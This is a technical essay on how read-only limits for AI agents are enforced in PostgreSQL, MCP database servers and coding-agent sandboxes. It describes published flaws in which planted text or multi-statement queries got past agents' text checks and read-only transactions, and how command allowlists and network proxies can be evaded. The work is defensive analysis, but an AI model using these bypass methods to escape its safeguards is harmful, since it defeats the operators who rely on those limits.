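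With the SELECT-only role, whether calling `stock_report` can update `products` depends on the function's definition and on the privileges of its owner and the agent's role. A SECURITY INVOKER version fails because the agent's role lacks the UPDATE privilege. A SECURITY DEFINER version succeeds if its owner can update `products` and the agent's role can execute the function, and both are likely unless someone has changed the defaults. If the owner revokes the EXECUTE privilege from PUBLIC, PostgreSQL refuses the call before the function starts.

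## Which effects the execution layer misses

A read-only transaction stops the UPDATE inside `stock_report` because PostgreSQL's developers put UPDATE on a list of forbidden commands and built a check into the code that runs it. An effect still happens if it isn't on the list or if the code that causes it lacks the check. The manual describes read-only as a "high-level notion", which allows for such gaps.

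Many of the writes that read-only mode lets through are harmless. For example, PostgreSQL may write temporary files to sort a large result. In version 19, a query that reads a table can also record which parts of it contain only rows that every transaction can see. The PostgreSQL project says this saves work in later clean-ups. Neither kind of write changes the answer to a later query. But read-only mode has also let through writes that changed stored data, on the same server and on others.

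### Large objects

A *large object* is a file-like piece of data, such as a photograph, that PostgreSQL stores outside ordinary tables. Applications create, change and delete large objects by calling functions, which a SELECT can do. Suppose the shop kept its product photographs as large objects and the agent's role owned them. Before PostgreSQL 16, the agent could have deleted a photograph in a read-only transaction by sending a SELECT that called `lo_unlink`.

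In *Prevent writes on large objects in read-only transactions*, Nagata (2022) reported to PostgreSQL's developers that several functions could write large objects in read-only transactions, and that the changes remained after the transaction ended. Nagata proposed that PostgreSQL refuse these calls with a clear error.

Michael Paquier, the developer who later committed the patch, at first opposed it because the behaviour had existed for years without complaints and refusing the calls might break working applications. Robert Haas, another developer, answered that the behaviour was arguably just incorrect, and that Nagata's message was itself a complaint. Lane thought that people had not noticed the problem, rather than that they had accepted it. Lane also doubted that anyone could plausibly define "read-only" to exclude large objects, since they are inside the database.

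The final patch added the check to ten functions, with a test for each. Nagata left the check out of a lower-level writing routine because other internal routines that write to PostgreSQL's system tables also rely on the calling code to do it. Any new function that uses these routines is covered only if its developer remembers to add the check.

Paquier wrote in the July 2022 commit message that such operations "would already fail", but in confusing ways. This is true of the message's example, a server in *recovery*, the log-replaying state that a hot standby is always in. Nagata had found the same failures there. On an ordinary server, however, the functions succeeded in read-only transactions, so the patch changed what those transactions could do as well as the wording of an error.

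The standby did better because its limit works at a lower level. Read-only mode depends on a check in each operation that writes. A standby cannot assign the numbers that new objects and writing transactions need, so it stopped these functions even though nobody had thought to forbid them. This would protect the photographs, but a model would learn little from errors such as "cannot assign OIDs during recovery", an internal message that users were not supposed to see.

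Permissions would also have protected the photographs. Each large object has an owner and its own privileges, so a role that owned none of the photographs could not have deleted them in any transaction mode.

### How far "read-only" should reach

Lane asked whether the principle meant that a read-only transaction should refuse `pg_file_write()`, an add-on function that lets administrators write files on the server, or `random()`, which changes the internal state of the session's random number generator with each call. Lane thought refusing `random()` was obviously silly but was unsure about `pg_file_write()`. Lane suggested that the limit should be "no changes to database state that's visible to other sessions".

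This limit is sensible for most of the shop's queries. It forbids changing the price of a mug or deleting a photograph, because the shop's other users would see the result. It allows `random()` and lets the agent work out a sales report in a temporary table, which no other session can read. It doesn't cover files or other machines, so a shop that also wants to prevent effects outside the database needs more than this limit.

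Haas agreed with the limit and doubted that PostgreSQL could go further in any principled way, because somebody can install a C function that does anything. PostgreSQL can do a fairly good job of stopping that function from obtaining a transaction number or writing to the database's log of changes, because both require PostgreSQL's own code, but it can't stop the function from writing directly to a file. Haas also thought the idea of an outside write was unclear. A query can cause PostgreSQL to add a line to its server log file, but Haas wouldn't call a function read-write for that reason alone. Paquier added that some outside writes are useful, such as changing a configuration file while a server is in recovery.

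Haas is convincing about what PostgreSQL can do, but the operating system carries out the file write and could block it. A sandbox could limit the database server to its own directories and block its connections to unknown machines. But the sandbox covers the whole server, so it would apply the same limits to the agent's queries and the cashier's. It also couldn't protect PostgreSQL's data files, because the server has to write to them. The shop would still need database permissions to stop the agent from calling functions that write files. By default, only a superuser can install a C function, which is another reason not to connect the agent as a superuser.

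### A read that writes on another server

PostgreSQL can also make a table on another server look like a local one. The local name is a *foreign table*, and `postgres_fdw` is the extension that connects it to another PostgreSQL server. Suppose the shop has a foreign table called `warehouse_stock`, which stands for a view on the warehouse's server. The view calls a function that, like `stock_report`, also marks low items for reordering. Before version 19, a read by the shop's agent could change the warehouse's data as follows:

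1. The agent starts a read-only transaction on the shop's server and sends a SELECT on `warehouse_stock`.
2. The shop's server finds only a read of a foreign table and allows it.
3. `postgres_fdw` opens a second transaction on the warehouse's server, in read/write mode.
4. The warehouse's server runs the view's function, which updates its table.

Fujita (2025), in *Options to control remote transactions’ access/deferrable modes in postgres_fdw*, showed that a local read-only transaction in PostgreSQL can change data on a remote server. In the example, a SELECT triggered a remote function that doubled the text in each row of a two-row table, so "foo" became "foofoo". PostgreSQL correctly enforced the read-only limit locally, refusing a plain INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE on a foreign table, but `postgres_fdw` didn't pass the limit on to the remote server, which did the writing.

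Fujita first proposed an option to make remote transactions inherit read-only mode. Ashutosh Bapat, another developer, objected that the behaviour was either a fault or it wasn't, and that users should not have to choose. Lane agreed, because much code has to work under whichever setting someone else has picked. With an option, the developer of an agent's guard would also have needed to know how the owner had configured each foreign server.

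Fujita dropped the option and committed the change for all foreign servers on 1 June 2025. He noted in the commit message that nobody had reported the problem from the field, although it was as old as `postgres_fdw`. Fujii Masao replied that the manual had never clearly described the old behaviour, so some systems might rely on it and users might see the fix as a change of behaviour. The change had also arrived after the deadline for new features in version 18. Haas thought it was probably desirable but saw no consensus for it, and Fujita reverted it within days.

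When Fujita proposed the change again for version 19, Fujii raised a stronger objection. Every transaction on a standby is read-only, so if remote transactions inherited that mode, no query on a standby could write to another server through `postgres_fdw`, and users would have no way to switch this off. Fujii had had no trouble with the old behaviour and was concerned that the change would break existing uses for no clear benefit.

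Fujita had not considered standbys, but argued that a read-only transaction should guarantee read-only access and reported support from participants at a developers' meeting in Yokohama. Bapat said that people who expect this protection on the main server will expect it on a standby too. The disagreement was partly about how many applications would break. Bapat doubted that many people wrote to other servers from a standby, but acknowledged that there was no ready data on this.

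Fujii's objection also matters when the shop chooses its limits. A hot standby is the strictest option for the shop's own data, but before version 19 an agent on one could still cause writes on the warehouse's server.

Fujita's second commit, on 5 April 2026, is part of version 19. Fujita left older versions unchanged to avoid breaking applications, so a shop on version 18 can't rely on its own read-only mode to protect the warehouse. On any version, the shop can ask the warehouse for a login with few privileges, which the warehouse's server enforces itself. Functions that run with their owner's privileges can still exceed those of the login, as they can on the shop's own server.

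### What the version 19 fix leaves out

PostgreSQL (2026) notes in its list of incompatibilities for version 19 that read-only transactions "can no longer modify rows processed by postgres_fdw sessions". This is a fair summary for most users, but someone designing a guard also needs to know the exceptions.

*Login triggers*, functions that a database runs whenever someone connects, are a deliberate exception. Fujii pointed out in 2025 that opening a connection to a remote server could run such a trigger there, and that the trigger could write. Fujita kept this behaviour because it seemed reasonable for the usual uses of login triggers, and added a note about it to the manual. If the warehouse uses a trigger to record who connects, it presumably wants that record even when the shop only reads. But the shop's agent then causes a write on another server, so "no effect outside the database" is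 no longer strictly true.

According to the commit message, applications can still write to other servers by declaring their transactions read/write or by using a different tool, such as the `dblink` extension. Read-only mode on the shop's server therefore doesn't cover every connection a query can open. The shop should install `dblink` only if it needs it, and should then make sure that the agent's role can't call the extension's functions.

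In September, Fujii (2026), in *postgres_fdw*, reported five corner cases in the new code. In two of them, the remote server could still write after the local transaction had switched to read-only mode partway through. The other three were not ways to write from a read-only transaction:

- When the local transaction was read/write, the remote one could follow the remote server's default instead, contrary to the manual.
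- Queries to servers running PostgreSQL 9.0 or older could fail, because those versions don't recognise one of the modes that the new code passes on.
- A query from a server to itself could wait forever, with each of two transactions waiting for the other.

Fujita replied the same day and added the report to the project's list of open items for version 19. In late November, the PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* page listed no open issues, but it didn't list the five cases as resolved either, so it doesn't show whether anyone has fixed them. The two cases that involve writes can occur only in a transaction that begins in read/write mode, so the shop's MCP server can prevent them by making every transaction read-only from its first statement.

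### Harm without a write

Even a perfect ban on writes would not protect the shop from other harms, most obviously disclosure. Table and column privileges and row policies work well against disclosure when a job never needs the data, but they are less precise when a job needs a little of it at a time. Suppose the shop has 4,000 customers and the dispatch clerk's agent looks up 30 addresses a day. A SELECT privilege on the address column lets the agent fetch all 4,000 customers' addresses in one query.

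A fixed tool can close most of that gap. The shop could revoke the agent's direct access to the table and give it a function that returns the address for one packed order. The agent could still look up many orders one by one, so the MCP server should also limit the number of calls.

Row policies can also fail. While preparing version 19, PostgreSQL's developers fixed a fault in an optimization that removes redundant joins of a table to itself. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, the optimization could drop a row policy's condition in certain queries that involved views. A read-only transaction would not have helped, because the harm would have come from the rows the query returned. Giving the agent no privileges on the table would have restricted it without relying on the row policy.

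The other kind of harm is load on the database. Suppose the agent writes a query to list the shop's 200,000 orders with their customers' names, but omits the condition that matches each order to its customer. PostgreSQL then pairs every order with every customer and produces 800 million rows. The query changes no data, but it may slow the till for everyone while it runs. This is an ordinary SQL mistake that a model can make without a planted instruction.

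A query can also use too many resources because of a fault in the database. PostgreSQL's developers fixed two such faults before releasing version 19. In one, certain queries could reserve up to 64 GB of memory based on an estimated row count. In the other, some calculations over groups of rows never finished. A guard that reads the query's text is unlikely to detect either fault.

PostgreSQL's limits on load, like its limits on writing, differ in who can remove them. The setting `statement_timeout` cancels any statement that runs too long, but the agent's own session can change it, so the MCP server should time queries itself and cancel slow ones from outside the session. A role's connection limit is firmer because an ordinary role can't raise its own. The setting `temp_file_limit`, which caps the disk space a session's queries may use for temporary files, is also firmer because only a superuser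 or someone with special permission can change it. None of these limits firmly caps memory. Running the agent's queries on a standby keeps most of the load away from the till, even when a limit fails.

### Writing down what each limit covers

"The agent is read-only" doesn't tell the shop's owner which of these effects the database would stop. A written list does. For PostgreSQL, the list could begin like this:

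| Effect | Does a read-only transaction stop it? | What else addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a row in an ordinary table | Yes | A role without write privileges |
| Changing or deleting a large object | Yes, since version 16 | Ownership and privileges of the object |
| Writing to another server through `postgres_fdw` | Since version 19, with exceptions | A remote login with few privileges |
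| Writing a file or running a command on the database's host | No | A role that isn't a superuser, and a sandbox around the server |
| Disclosing private data | No | Table and column privileges, row policies and fixed tools |
| Slowing the database for others | No | Time and connection limits, or a separate server |

Before versions 16 and 19, anyone who relied on the name "read-only" would have got two rows of the second column wrong. In both cases, the faults had existed for years and almost nobody had reported them. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a limit covers an effect, especially one that ordinary applications rarely have reason to attempt.

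The list also needs a version number, because an upgrade can widen a permission as well as narrow it. PostgreSQL's built-in role `pg_read_all_data` is meant for making backups without a superuser, and in version 19 it can also read large objects. If the shop had given the agent this role as a quick way to allow reads, the upgrade would let the agent read any scanned invoices stored as large objects, without anyone changing its permissions.

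New code can also lack the database's existing access checks, because developers have to add them to each new route to the data. Version 19 has a faster method of enforcing foreign keys, the rules that require, for example, every order to belong to an existing customer. An early implementation of this method ran functions without checking whether the role had permission to execute them. The developers corrected it before the first release candidate.

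Nagata's patch came with a test for every function it blocked, and the shop could keep such a list accurate in the same way, using a copy of its database. For each row of the table, a short script would log in as the agent and attempt the effect: change a price, delete a test photograph, write to a test table on the warehouse's server, read an address, or run a query that takes too long. The owner would run the script after every upgrade and every change to the agent's permissions, and compare the results with the list.

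## Which layer failed in published database flaws

The shop's test script can only find gaps that its author thought to test. Security researchers have found and published others in database tools that people already use with agents. Most of these flaws have a *CVE number*, which identifies a flaw across different notices and databases. The guards failed in several ways, but in most cases the damage then depended on what the agent's database role could do.

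### A first-word test with nothing behind it

ExecuteAutomation publishes an MCP server that connects agents to PostgreSQL, SQLite and Microsoft SQL Server. Its tool for read-only queries accepted any text that began with SELECT. The rest of the text could call functions with side effects or contain further statements, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-59333. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates its severity 8.1 out of 10.

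The tool's code had no second limit, so only the database role restricted what an admitted query could do. An agent might have been able to cut off other people's queries, but PostgreSQL normally lets a role end only sessions that run under the same role. If the shop's agent had its own role, it could have interrupted other agents but not the till. If it shared a role with the till, it could have stopped sales.

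The advisory recommends refusing calls that contain more than one statement and setting narrow permissions in the database. The shop can set those permissions without waiting for a fix from ExecuteAutomation. In late May 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *@executeautomation/database-server* (2025), a record from a service that tracks software packages, listed no repaired version. The latest release was a year old, and the package had about 3,800 downloads in the previous month. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (2025), from the US government's list of flaws, the problem affects only the copy on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

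### Two AWS flaws and one release that fixed both

AWS's PostgreSQL server for agents used a denylist to enforce its default read-only mode. The list was incomplete (CVE-2026-85787), so some text that changed data got through. AWS fixed this in version 1.1.7, released on 25 June 2026, by adding the missing entries, including a function that changes session settings. The new version also blocks a few dangerous operations even when the owner has allowed writes.

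The repaired guard is still a denylist, so it may prove incomplete again. AWS published its notice on 4 September, ten weeks after the repair, so operators who updated only in response to security notices went without the fix until then. A role with no write privileges would have protected the tables whether or not the server had been updated.

The second flaw shows more directly why the agent's database role matters. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), the same text check could admit a statement that ran a program on the database's host machine. An attacker could exploit this without an account by planting an instruction in content that the agent processed. But the flaw affected only self-managed PostgreSQL servers where the agent's role was a superuser or had the privilege to run programs on the host.

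Suppose two shops run the same faulty version on their own machines, and the same planted instruction reaches both agents. The first shop uses the role that AWS recommends, with permission only to connect, look up objects and read. The statement passes the text check, but PostgreSQL rejects it and the staff see an error. The second shop connects its agent as a superuser because that was the quickest way to get it working. The program runs there, and the attacker may reach files and other systems as well as the database.

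A read-only transaction would not have helped the second shop, since it doesn't stop programs from running on the host. Version 1.1.7 fixed this flaw too, but a shop with the recommended role was never exposed to it, because that role lacks the required privilege.

AWS's MySQL server had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-85788, in which comments inside a statement could make the read-only check misclassify it. AWS corrected the check in version 1.0.23 and advised owners to withhold MySQL's FILE privilege unless they need it. That privilege lets a database user read and write files on the host, so withholding it limits the damage if the check fails again.

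### A read-only transaction that the query could end

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a *reference server* for PostgreSQL, meant as an example of how to build an MCP server. Unlike the servers from ExecuteAutomation and AWS, it relied on the database to enforce read-only access. For each call, the server did the following:

1. It took a database connection from a *pool*, a set of open connections that different calls share.
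2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's text to PostgreSQL.
4. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in which the agent's text could contain several statements, and one of them could end the read-only transaction so that the rest ran without its limits. PostgreSQL enforced read-only mode correctly until the transaction ended, so the mistake was letting the agent's text end it.

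This case counts against always trusting the database over a text check. The limit was in the right place, but the agent could remove it, just as it can override a read-only default.

#### Why a restricted role left session settings exposed

Datadog Security Labs recommends a restricted role in any case, because it blocks unauthorized writes even after the transaction has ended. But the role doesn't protect session settings, such as the query time limit, because table privileges don't control whether the agent can change them.

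In most programs, a changed setting disappears when the user disconnects. The reference server returned the connection to the pool with the setting still changed, so the next call on it, possibly from another user, would run with that setting. The final rollback would normally have cancelled the change, but it had no effect because a command in the query text had already ended the transaction.

Suppose the dispatch clerk's agent reads a planted note and sets the time limit to one millisecond. The weekend cashier's agent then gets the same connection and asks which mugs are running low. PostgreSQL cancels the query almost at once, even though the cashier's agent has a role with every privilege it needs. By default, the pool closes a connection after it has been idle for ten seconds, so the fault would clear quickly on a quiet evening but could last for hours on a busy Saturday.

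#### A repair in two parts

Datadog's patch dealt with each problem separately. It sent the agent's text as a *prepared statement*, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time, so nothing could follow a statement that ended the transaction. The patch also closed the connection after every call, so no changed setting could reach the next user. This adds a short delay to each call while the server opens a new connection.

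The limit of one statement per call is partly a syntactic check, because it restricts the text's form regardless of what the text would do. But PostgreSQL applies the limit with its own parser, so the number of statements counted can't differ from the number the database will run. The read-only transaction is still what blocks writes.

Getting the repair to users took longer than writing it:

| Date | Event |
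|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog reports it independently and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, releases the repair |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs its source code and archives the server |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic marks the server as deprecated |

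Anthropic archived the server just over six months after releasing it, but never published the repaired code as a new npm package. In August 2025, the faulty package still had 21,000 downloads a week. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but many installations probably kept the flaw after the source code was fixed. For those installations, the database role was the only protection that didn't require replacing the server.

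### pgAdmin's two repairs

pgAdmin is a widely used graphical program for managing PostgreSQL databases. In March 2026, more than six months after Datadog published its findings, pgAdmin (2026) added an AI chat to its query tool. The assistant ran its queries in a read-only transaction and had the same flaw as the reference server.

OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026) describes a flaw in pgAdmin's assistant that an attacker could exploit by planting text in a row or table comment that the assistant would read. The assistant used the same database role as its user. If that role could write, the attacker could change data, and if it was a superuser, the attacker could run commands on the database's host. People often use pgAdmin for administration, so powerful roles are presumably common. A separate role for the assistant would have limited the damage without reducing the administrator's privileges.

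The first fix, in June, added a text check before the transaction. The query had to be exactly one statement beginning with one of six words, including SELECT and WITH. The fix sensibly kept the read-only transaction to catch writable CTEs and functions that write data, which a check of the first word misses.

But the check counted statements with sqlparse, a general-purpose parsing library. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) explains that sqlparse and PostgreSQL could differ on where quoted text ended, so the library could find one statement where PostgreSQL would run several. The transaction could again end early, which removed the backstop. The two layers were therefore not independent, because the transaction could catch what the text check missed only if the text check had stopped every attempt to end the transaction.

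The developers' first version of the second repair also failed. It called for prepared statements from the database driver, the library that connects pgAdmin to PostgreSQL, but this had no effect under pgAdmin's default settings, so it would not have protected most users. The corrected version turned prepared statements on for the assistant's own connection, which pgAdmin uses once and then discards. A test against a running PostgreSQL 18 server confirmed that the database now rejected the text that had got through before. The problem would have been hard to spot by reading the earlier code, because the code did request prepared statements.

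This repair came out in version 9.17 at the end of July, six weeks after the first repair, which pgAdmin (2026) called "an incomplete fix". pgAdmin lists no further flaw in the assistant's read-only guard in the two versions since then. A text guard in pgAdmin's data-export tool also interpreted some characters differently from the program that ran the command. Version 9.17 repaired that guard but missed a case, which version 9.19 fixed in October.

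A guard can also read less of the query than the database does. The validator in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, checked only the first part of the text the server was about to send. Akamai, a network and security company, reported the flaw to Apache in November 2025, and Apache issued a patch in December.

### The failures by layer

The table counts pgAdmin's original flaw and its failed first repair separately.

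| Layer that failed | Tool | What limited the damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check | ExecuteAutomation's server | The role's privileges | None listed by May 2026 |
| Text check | AWS's PostgreSQL server, data changes | The role's privileges | A longer denylist |
| Text check | AWS's PostgreSQL server, commands on the host | The role's privileges, which blocked the commands unless they were unusually broad | Version 1.1.7 of the server |
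| Text check | AWS's MySQL server | The database user's privileges | A corrected text check |
| Text check | Apache Doris server | Not reported | A patch to the server |
| Read-only transaction | Anthropic's reference server | The role's privileges, except for session settings | One statement per call and a fresh connection |
| Read-only transaction | pgAdmin, original flaw | The role's privileges | A text check in front of the transaction |
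| Text check, then read-only transaction | pgAdmin, after the first repair | The role's privileges | Prepared statements on a single-use connection |

Text checks failed in six of the eight rows, but that doesn't show that they fail more often than database limits. If most database servers for agents use text checks, as SqlAugur's developer believes, most of the reported failures will involve text checks even if the two methods are equally reliable. Calculating failure rates would require knowing how many tools use each method, and nobody appears to have counted them.

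Reported flaws don't come from a random sample of tools either. Researchers tend to examine popular programs with public source code, and a guard that a company wrote for its own agent may never get an outside review. Akamai looked more widely, using an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, and reported flaws in three. But those servers connect to many kinds of system besides databases, and the review may have missed flaws, so the 1% rate isn't a failure rate for database guards.

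Published records of flaws are especially likely to omit mistakes in setting up a database, because a CVE number normally describes a fault in a product. If a shop connects its agent as a superuser and the agent deletes the orders table, the shop has made a serious error, but the software has worked as documented and nobody issues a notice. Database privileges therefore look more dependable in these records than they are in practice, because the records include the cases where privileges limited a flaw and leave out many where an owner never set them.

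CVE-2026-87911 gives better evidence for privileges because it doesn't rely on counting tools. Two installations can run the same server version and have the same text check fail, and the role alone determines whether the command runs.

The notices also describe what an attacker could do, but they don't count actual attacks or accidents. A text check that stops a model's mistaken DELETE every week doesn't lead to a CVE number, so its everyday value doesn't appear in the record.

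## Whether the same division works for shell commands

In most of the published flaws, the agent's database role could limit the damage because every query had to go through the database. A *coding agent*, which writes and tests software, instead sends many of its actions to a *shell*, which reads typed commands and starts other programs. Those programs can change files, contact other machines or start more programs.

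Suppose the shop's developer uses a coding agent to work on the shop's website. The agent edits the code, then sends `npm test`, which runs the project's automated tests. A guard can check the text of that command before it runs, and the operating system can limit what the command does. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editors Cursor and Zed all offer both protections but combine them differently.

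### How a command allowlist works

The developer can allow `npm test` once so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. To apply that rule, the guard has to work out which programs a command line would start. `npm test && git push` runs the tests and, if they pass, uploads the code to a shared repository. A guard that checked only the start of the line would approve the upload along with the tests. Checking only the first word of a SQL query can cause the same mistake when the query begins with WITH, because a statement that changes data can follow.

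According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a line at operators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and runs it without asking the developer only if every part is allowed. It removes certain prefixes that only change how a program runs, such as `timeout 30`, which stops the program after 30 seconds. It then compares each part with the developer's rules, in which `*` stands for any text. A rule that denies a command overrides any rule that allows it. If Claude Code can't fully parse a line, it asks the developer.

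OpenAI's *Rules* describes a stricter match for Codex. A rule matches a command only if the command begins with the exact words the rule lists. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the line contains a variable, wildcard or redirect to a file, Codex compares the whole line with the rules as a single command.

The table shows how both products treat four commands when the developer has allowed `npm test` with any further arguments.

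| Command | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Matches the rule | Matches the rule |
| `timeout 30 npm test` | Matches after Claude Code removes the prefix | Doesn't match, because the first word is `timeout` |
| `npm test && git push` | The upload needs its own approval | The upload needs its own approval |
| `npm test > results.txt` | Matches, but Claude Code also checks whether the agent may write to the file | Doesn't match, because Codex doesn't split a line with a redirect |

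Claude Code also has a built-in list of commands that only read, such as `ls`, which lists files. The exceptions to this list show how hard it is to define a read in a shell. Moving to another folder is harmless, and so is using the version-control program git to see which files have changed. But Claude Code asks for permission before doing both in one line, because running git in a new folder can start *hooks*, small programs stored in that folder.

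### An allowed program runs code the guard hasn't read

`npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under "test". The tests might only compare some numbers, or they might empty the orders table of whichever database they connect to. The text is the same in both cases because, like a call to `stock_report()`, it names code stored somewhere else.

A coding agent makes this problem worse because it can change the stored code. The `shop_agent` role can't redefine `stock_report` because it doesn't own the function. But a coding agent's job includes editing the files that `npm test` runs, so a developer who allows that command also allows any code the agent writes into those files.

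More detailed rules about arguments don't solve this, and Anthropic calls them fragile. In its example, a rule meant to cover `curl` downloads from GitHub doesn't match if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`. These gaps would cause needless prompts if the rule allowed downloads, and would let some downloads through if it denied them. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* likewise describe such rules as protection against accidents.

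Many users write very broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June. The post also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with such a rule, so the combined share of active users is either about 48% or about 24%.

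Cursor's developers saw the same problem with their own allowlist. Their *Agent Sandboxing* reports that broad entries, and even an entry for the file-search program `find`, gave the agent more power than users wanted. The developers decided to build a sandbox rather than a much more detailed allowlist.

### What the operating system enforces

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to ask the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and a sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests. For `npm test`, this works as follows:

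1. The coding agent's software turns its settings into a set of limits. Typically, the command may write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and may not use the network.
2. On macOS, the software writes these limits into a profile for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, and starts the command through a program called `sandbox-exec`. On Linux, it usually starts the command through *bubblewrap*, which gives the command its own view of the disk and the network. In that view, most of the disk can be read-only while the project folder stays writable.
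3. `npm` starts the test program, which may start others. They all inherit the limits.
4. If a test tries to write to the developer's home folder, the kernel refuses and returns an error.
5. The error usually appears in the command's output, where the model can read it.

The third step can limit what a program does as it runs, which a text rule can't. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists test runners and package managers among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. The kernel can enforce those limits without checking what the tests contain, just as PostgreSQL can enforce its own without predicting whether a function will reach its UPDATE.

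A few files inside the project folder need extra protection because changes to them could alter the agent's limits or cause code to run later. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex keeps git's internal files and its own settings folder read-only, even where the agent may write to the surrounding files. This follows Schneider's requirement that a monitored program must not be able to alter its monitor.

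Reading is much less restricted. Zed lets commands read most of the disk by default (*Sandboxing*). Cursor does too, but in October it added a mode that asks before the agent reads outside the project (*Run Modes*). A default sandbox therefore resembles a read-only transaction, which restricts changes but not disclosure. Blocking the network stops a command from sending what it reads to another machine, but the command's output still goes into the model's context.

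### Filtering the network by hostname

Some tests need to download a package first, so a complete ban on network access may be too strict. The sandbox can instead leave one route open through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards a request only if the hostname, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, is on a list of allowed hosts.

The proxy can block harmless requests. Zed warns that programs which ignore the proxy settings, such as SSH, may not work even after the user has approved the host. The opposite error is possible in Codex, where the proxy is a separate feature that is off by default. A developer who turns on network access but not the proxy gives commands unrestricted access.

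A hostname is also only a name, and the address it points to can change. Codex blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort. If an attacker might control DNS, OpenAI advises adding limits at a lower level of the network.

A hostname also doesn't show what a request will do. Cursor's default list includes `github.com`, which hosts the shop's private repository and millions of public ones. The proxy acts while the command runs, but it decides by hostname, like a policy that allows a tool by its name.

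### Limits that Anthropic and Zed state

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover Claude Code's own file tools or the MCP servers connected to it, which are still subject to the permission rules. For sessions that skip all permission prompts, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine.

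Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The shop's developer would run into this the first time the tests needed a new package.

Zed's list of limits is more detailed. Both the operating system's security features and Zed's own code may contain bugs. The sandbox also can't protect anything the user has agreed to expose. For example, if the user lets the agent write to the home folder, the sandbox won't stop it from changing the login keys stored there.

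Zed also warns that code the agent writes can later run outside the sandbox. The agent is allowed to change a build file in the project folder, and the new code runs unsandboxed when the developer next runs that file from an ordinary terminal. Some editors' background programs also run project code without anyone typing a command. PostgreSQL has a similar risk when one user runs a function that another user defined. Reviewing the agent's changes before running them helps, but that is again a check on text.

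A sandbox may also be missing when the developer expects it. If bubblewrap isn't available on Linux, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in the output. On Windows, Zed runs the Linux sandbox inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. Zed can't guarantee the limits on writing for projects stored on the Windows drive, although it found no way to exploit this in its own tests.

### How four products combine the two layers

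Two of the four products, Claude Code and Cursor, now add a *classifier*, a language model that judges an action before it runs. Claude Code's classifier has been on by default, as part of *auto mode*, on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August. Cursor's classifier became part of its recommended default in May. A classifier still checks actions before they run, but it can use more than the command's text. Cursor's can open a script that the command would run, much as a database guard could fetch a function's definition.

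The table follows OpenAI's documentation from June, Zed's from August, and Anthropic's and Cursor's from the autumn.

| Product | What normally happens to a shell command | What happens when it needs more than the sandbox allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The classifier reviews it unless a rule already settles the matter. The sandbox is off by default. | With the sandbox on, an unlisted host leads to a prompt, or to the classifier in auto mode. |
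| Codex | It runs in the sandbox, which is on by default. | Codex asks the user, or a reviewing agent if the user has chosen one. |
| Cursor | It runs at once if it is on the allowlist. Otherwise it runs in the sandbox if possible, and the classifier reviews the rest. | The agent can run it again outside the sandbox if the classifier agrees. |
| Zed | Text rules decide whether it may start, and the sandbox then limits it. Zed's page doesn't state whether the sandbox is on by default. | The agent can request wider access, and Zed asks the user. |

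Codex's default also depends on the folder. It recommends the writable sandbox for folders under version control and a read-only one for other folders.

An allow rule works differently in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, it skips the prompt, but the sandbox still applies if it is on. In Codex, it lets the command run *outside* the sandbox. If the shop's developer allows `npm test` in Codex, all the tests run without the sandbox's limits, including any the agent has just written. Running every approved database query as a superuser would be a similar mistake. The developer seldom needs such a rule, because Codex already runs tests inside the sandbox without asking.

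A reply in Cursor's *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, from early 2026, explained that the sandbox was meant to replace the allowlist. By October, Cursor had switched to checking the allowlist first and using the sandbox for commands that weren't on it.

In all four products, when the sandbox blocks a command, a person or a model usually decides whether to allow it anyway. PostgreSQL is different, because an agent whose role lacks a privilege can't obtain it by asking. The sandbox therefore enforces firm limits on routine commands, but unusual commands, which are probably riskier, depend on a check made before they run. A sandboxed test that fails because it can't reach the warehouse's server may run again without limits if someone approves it in a hurry.

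An owner can make the limits firmer. Codex has a setting that keeps the sandbox on and turns off requests for exceptions. OpenAI permits its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes, so an engineer can't switch to full access. It also requires approval for unfamiliar network destinations.

### How far prompts fall

A sandbox should reduce interruptions, because a command that stays inside the sandbox's limits doesn't need an approval prompt. But the figures OpenAI and Cursor give for their newest modes measure the combined effect of a sandbox and an automatic reviewer.

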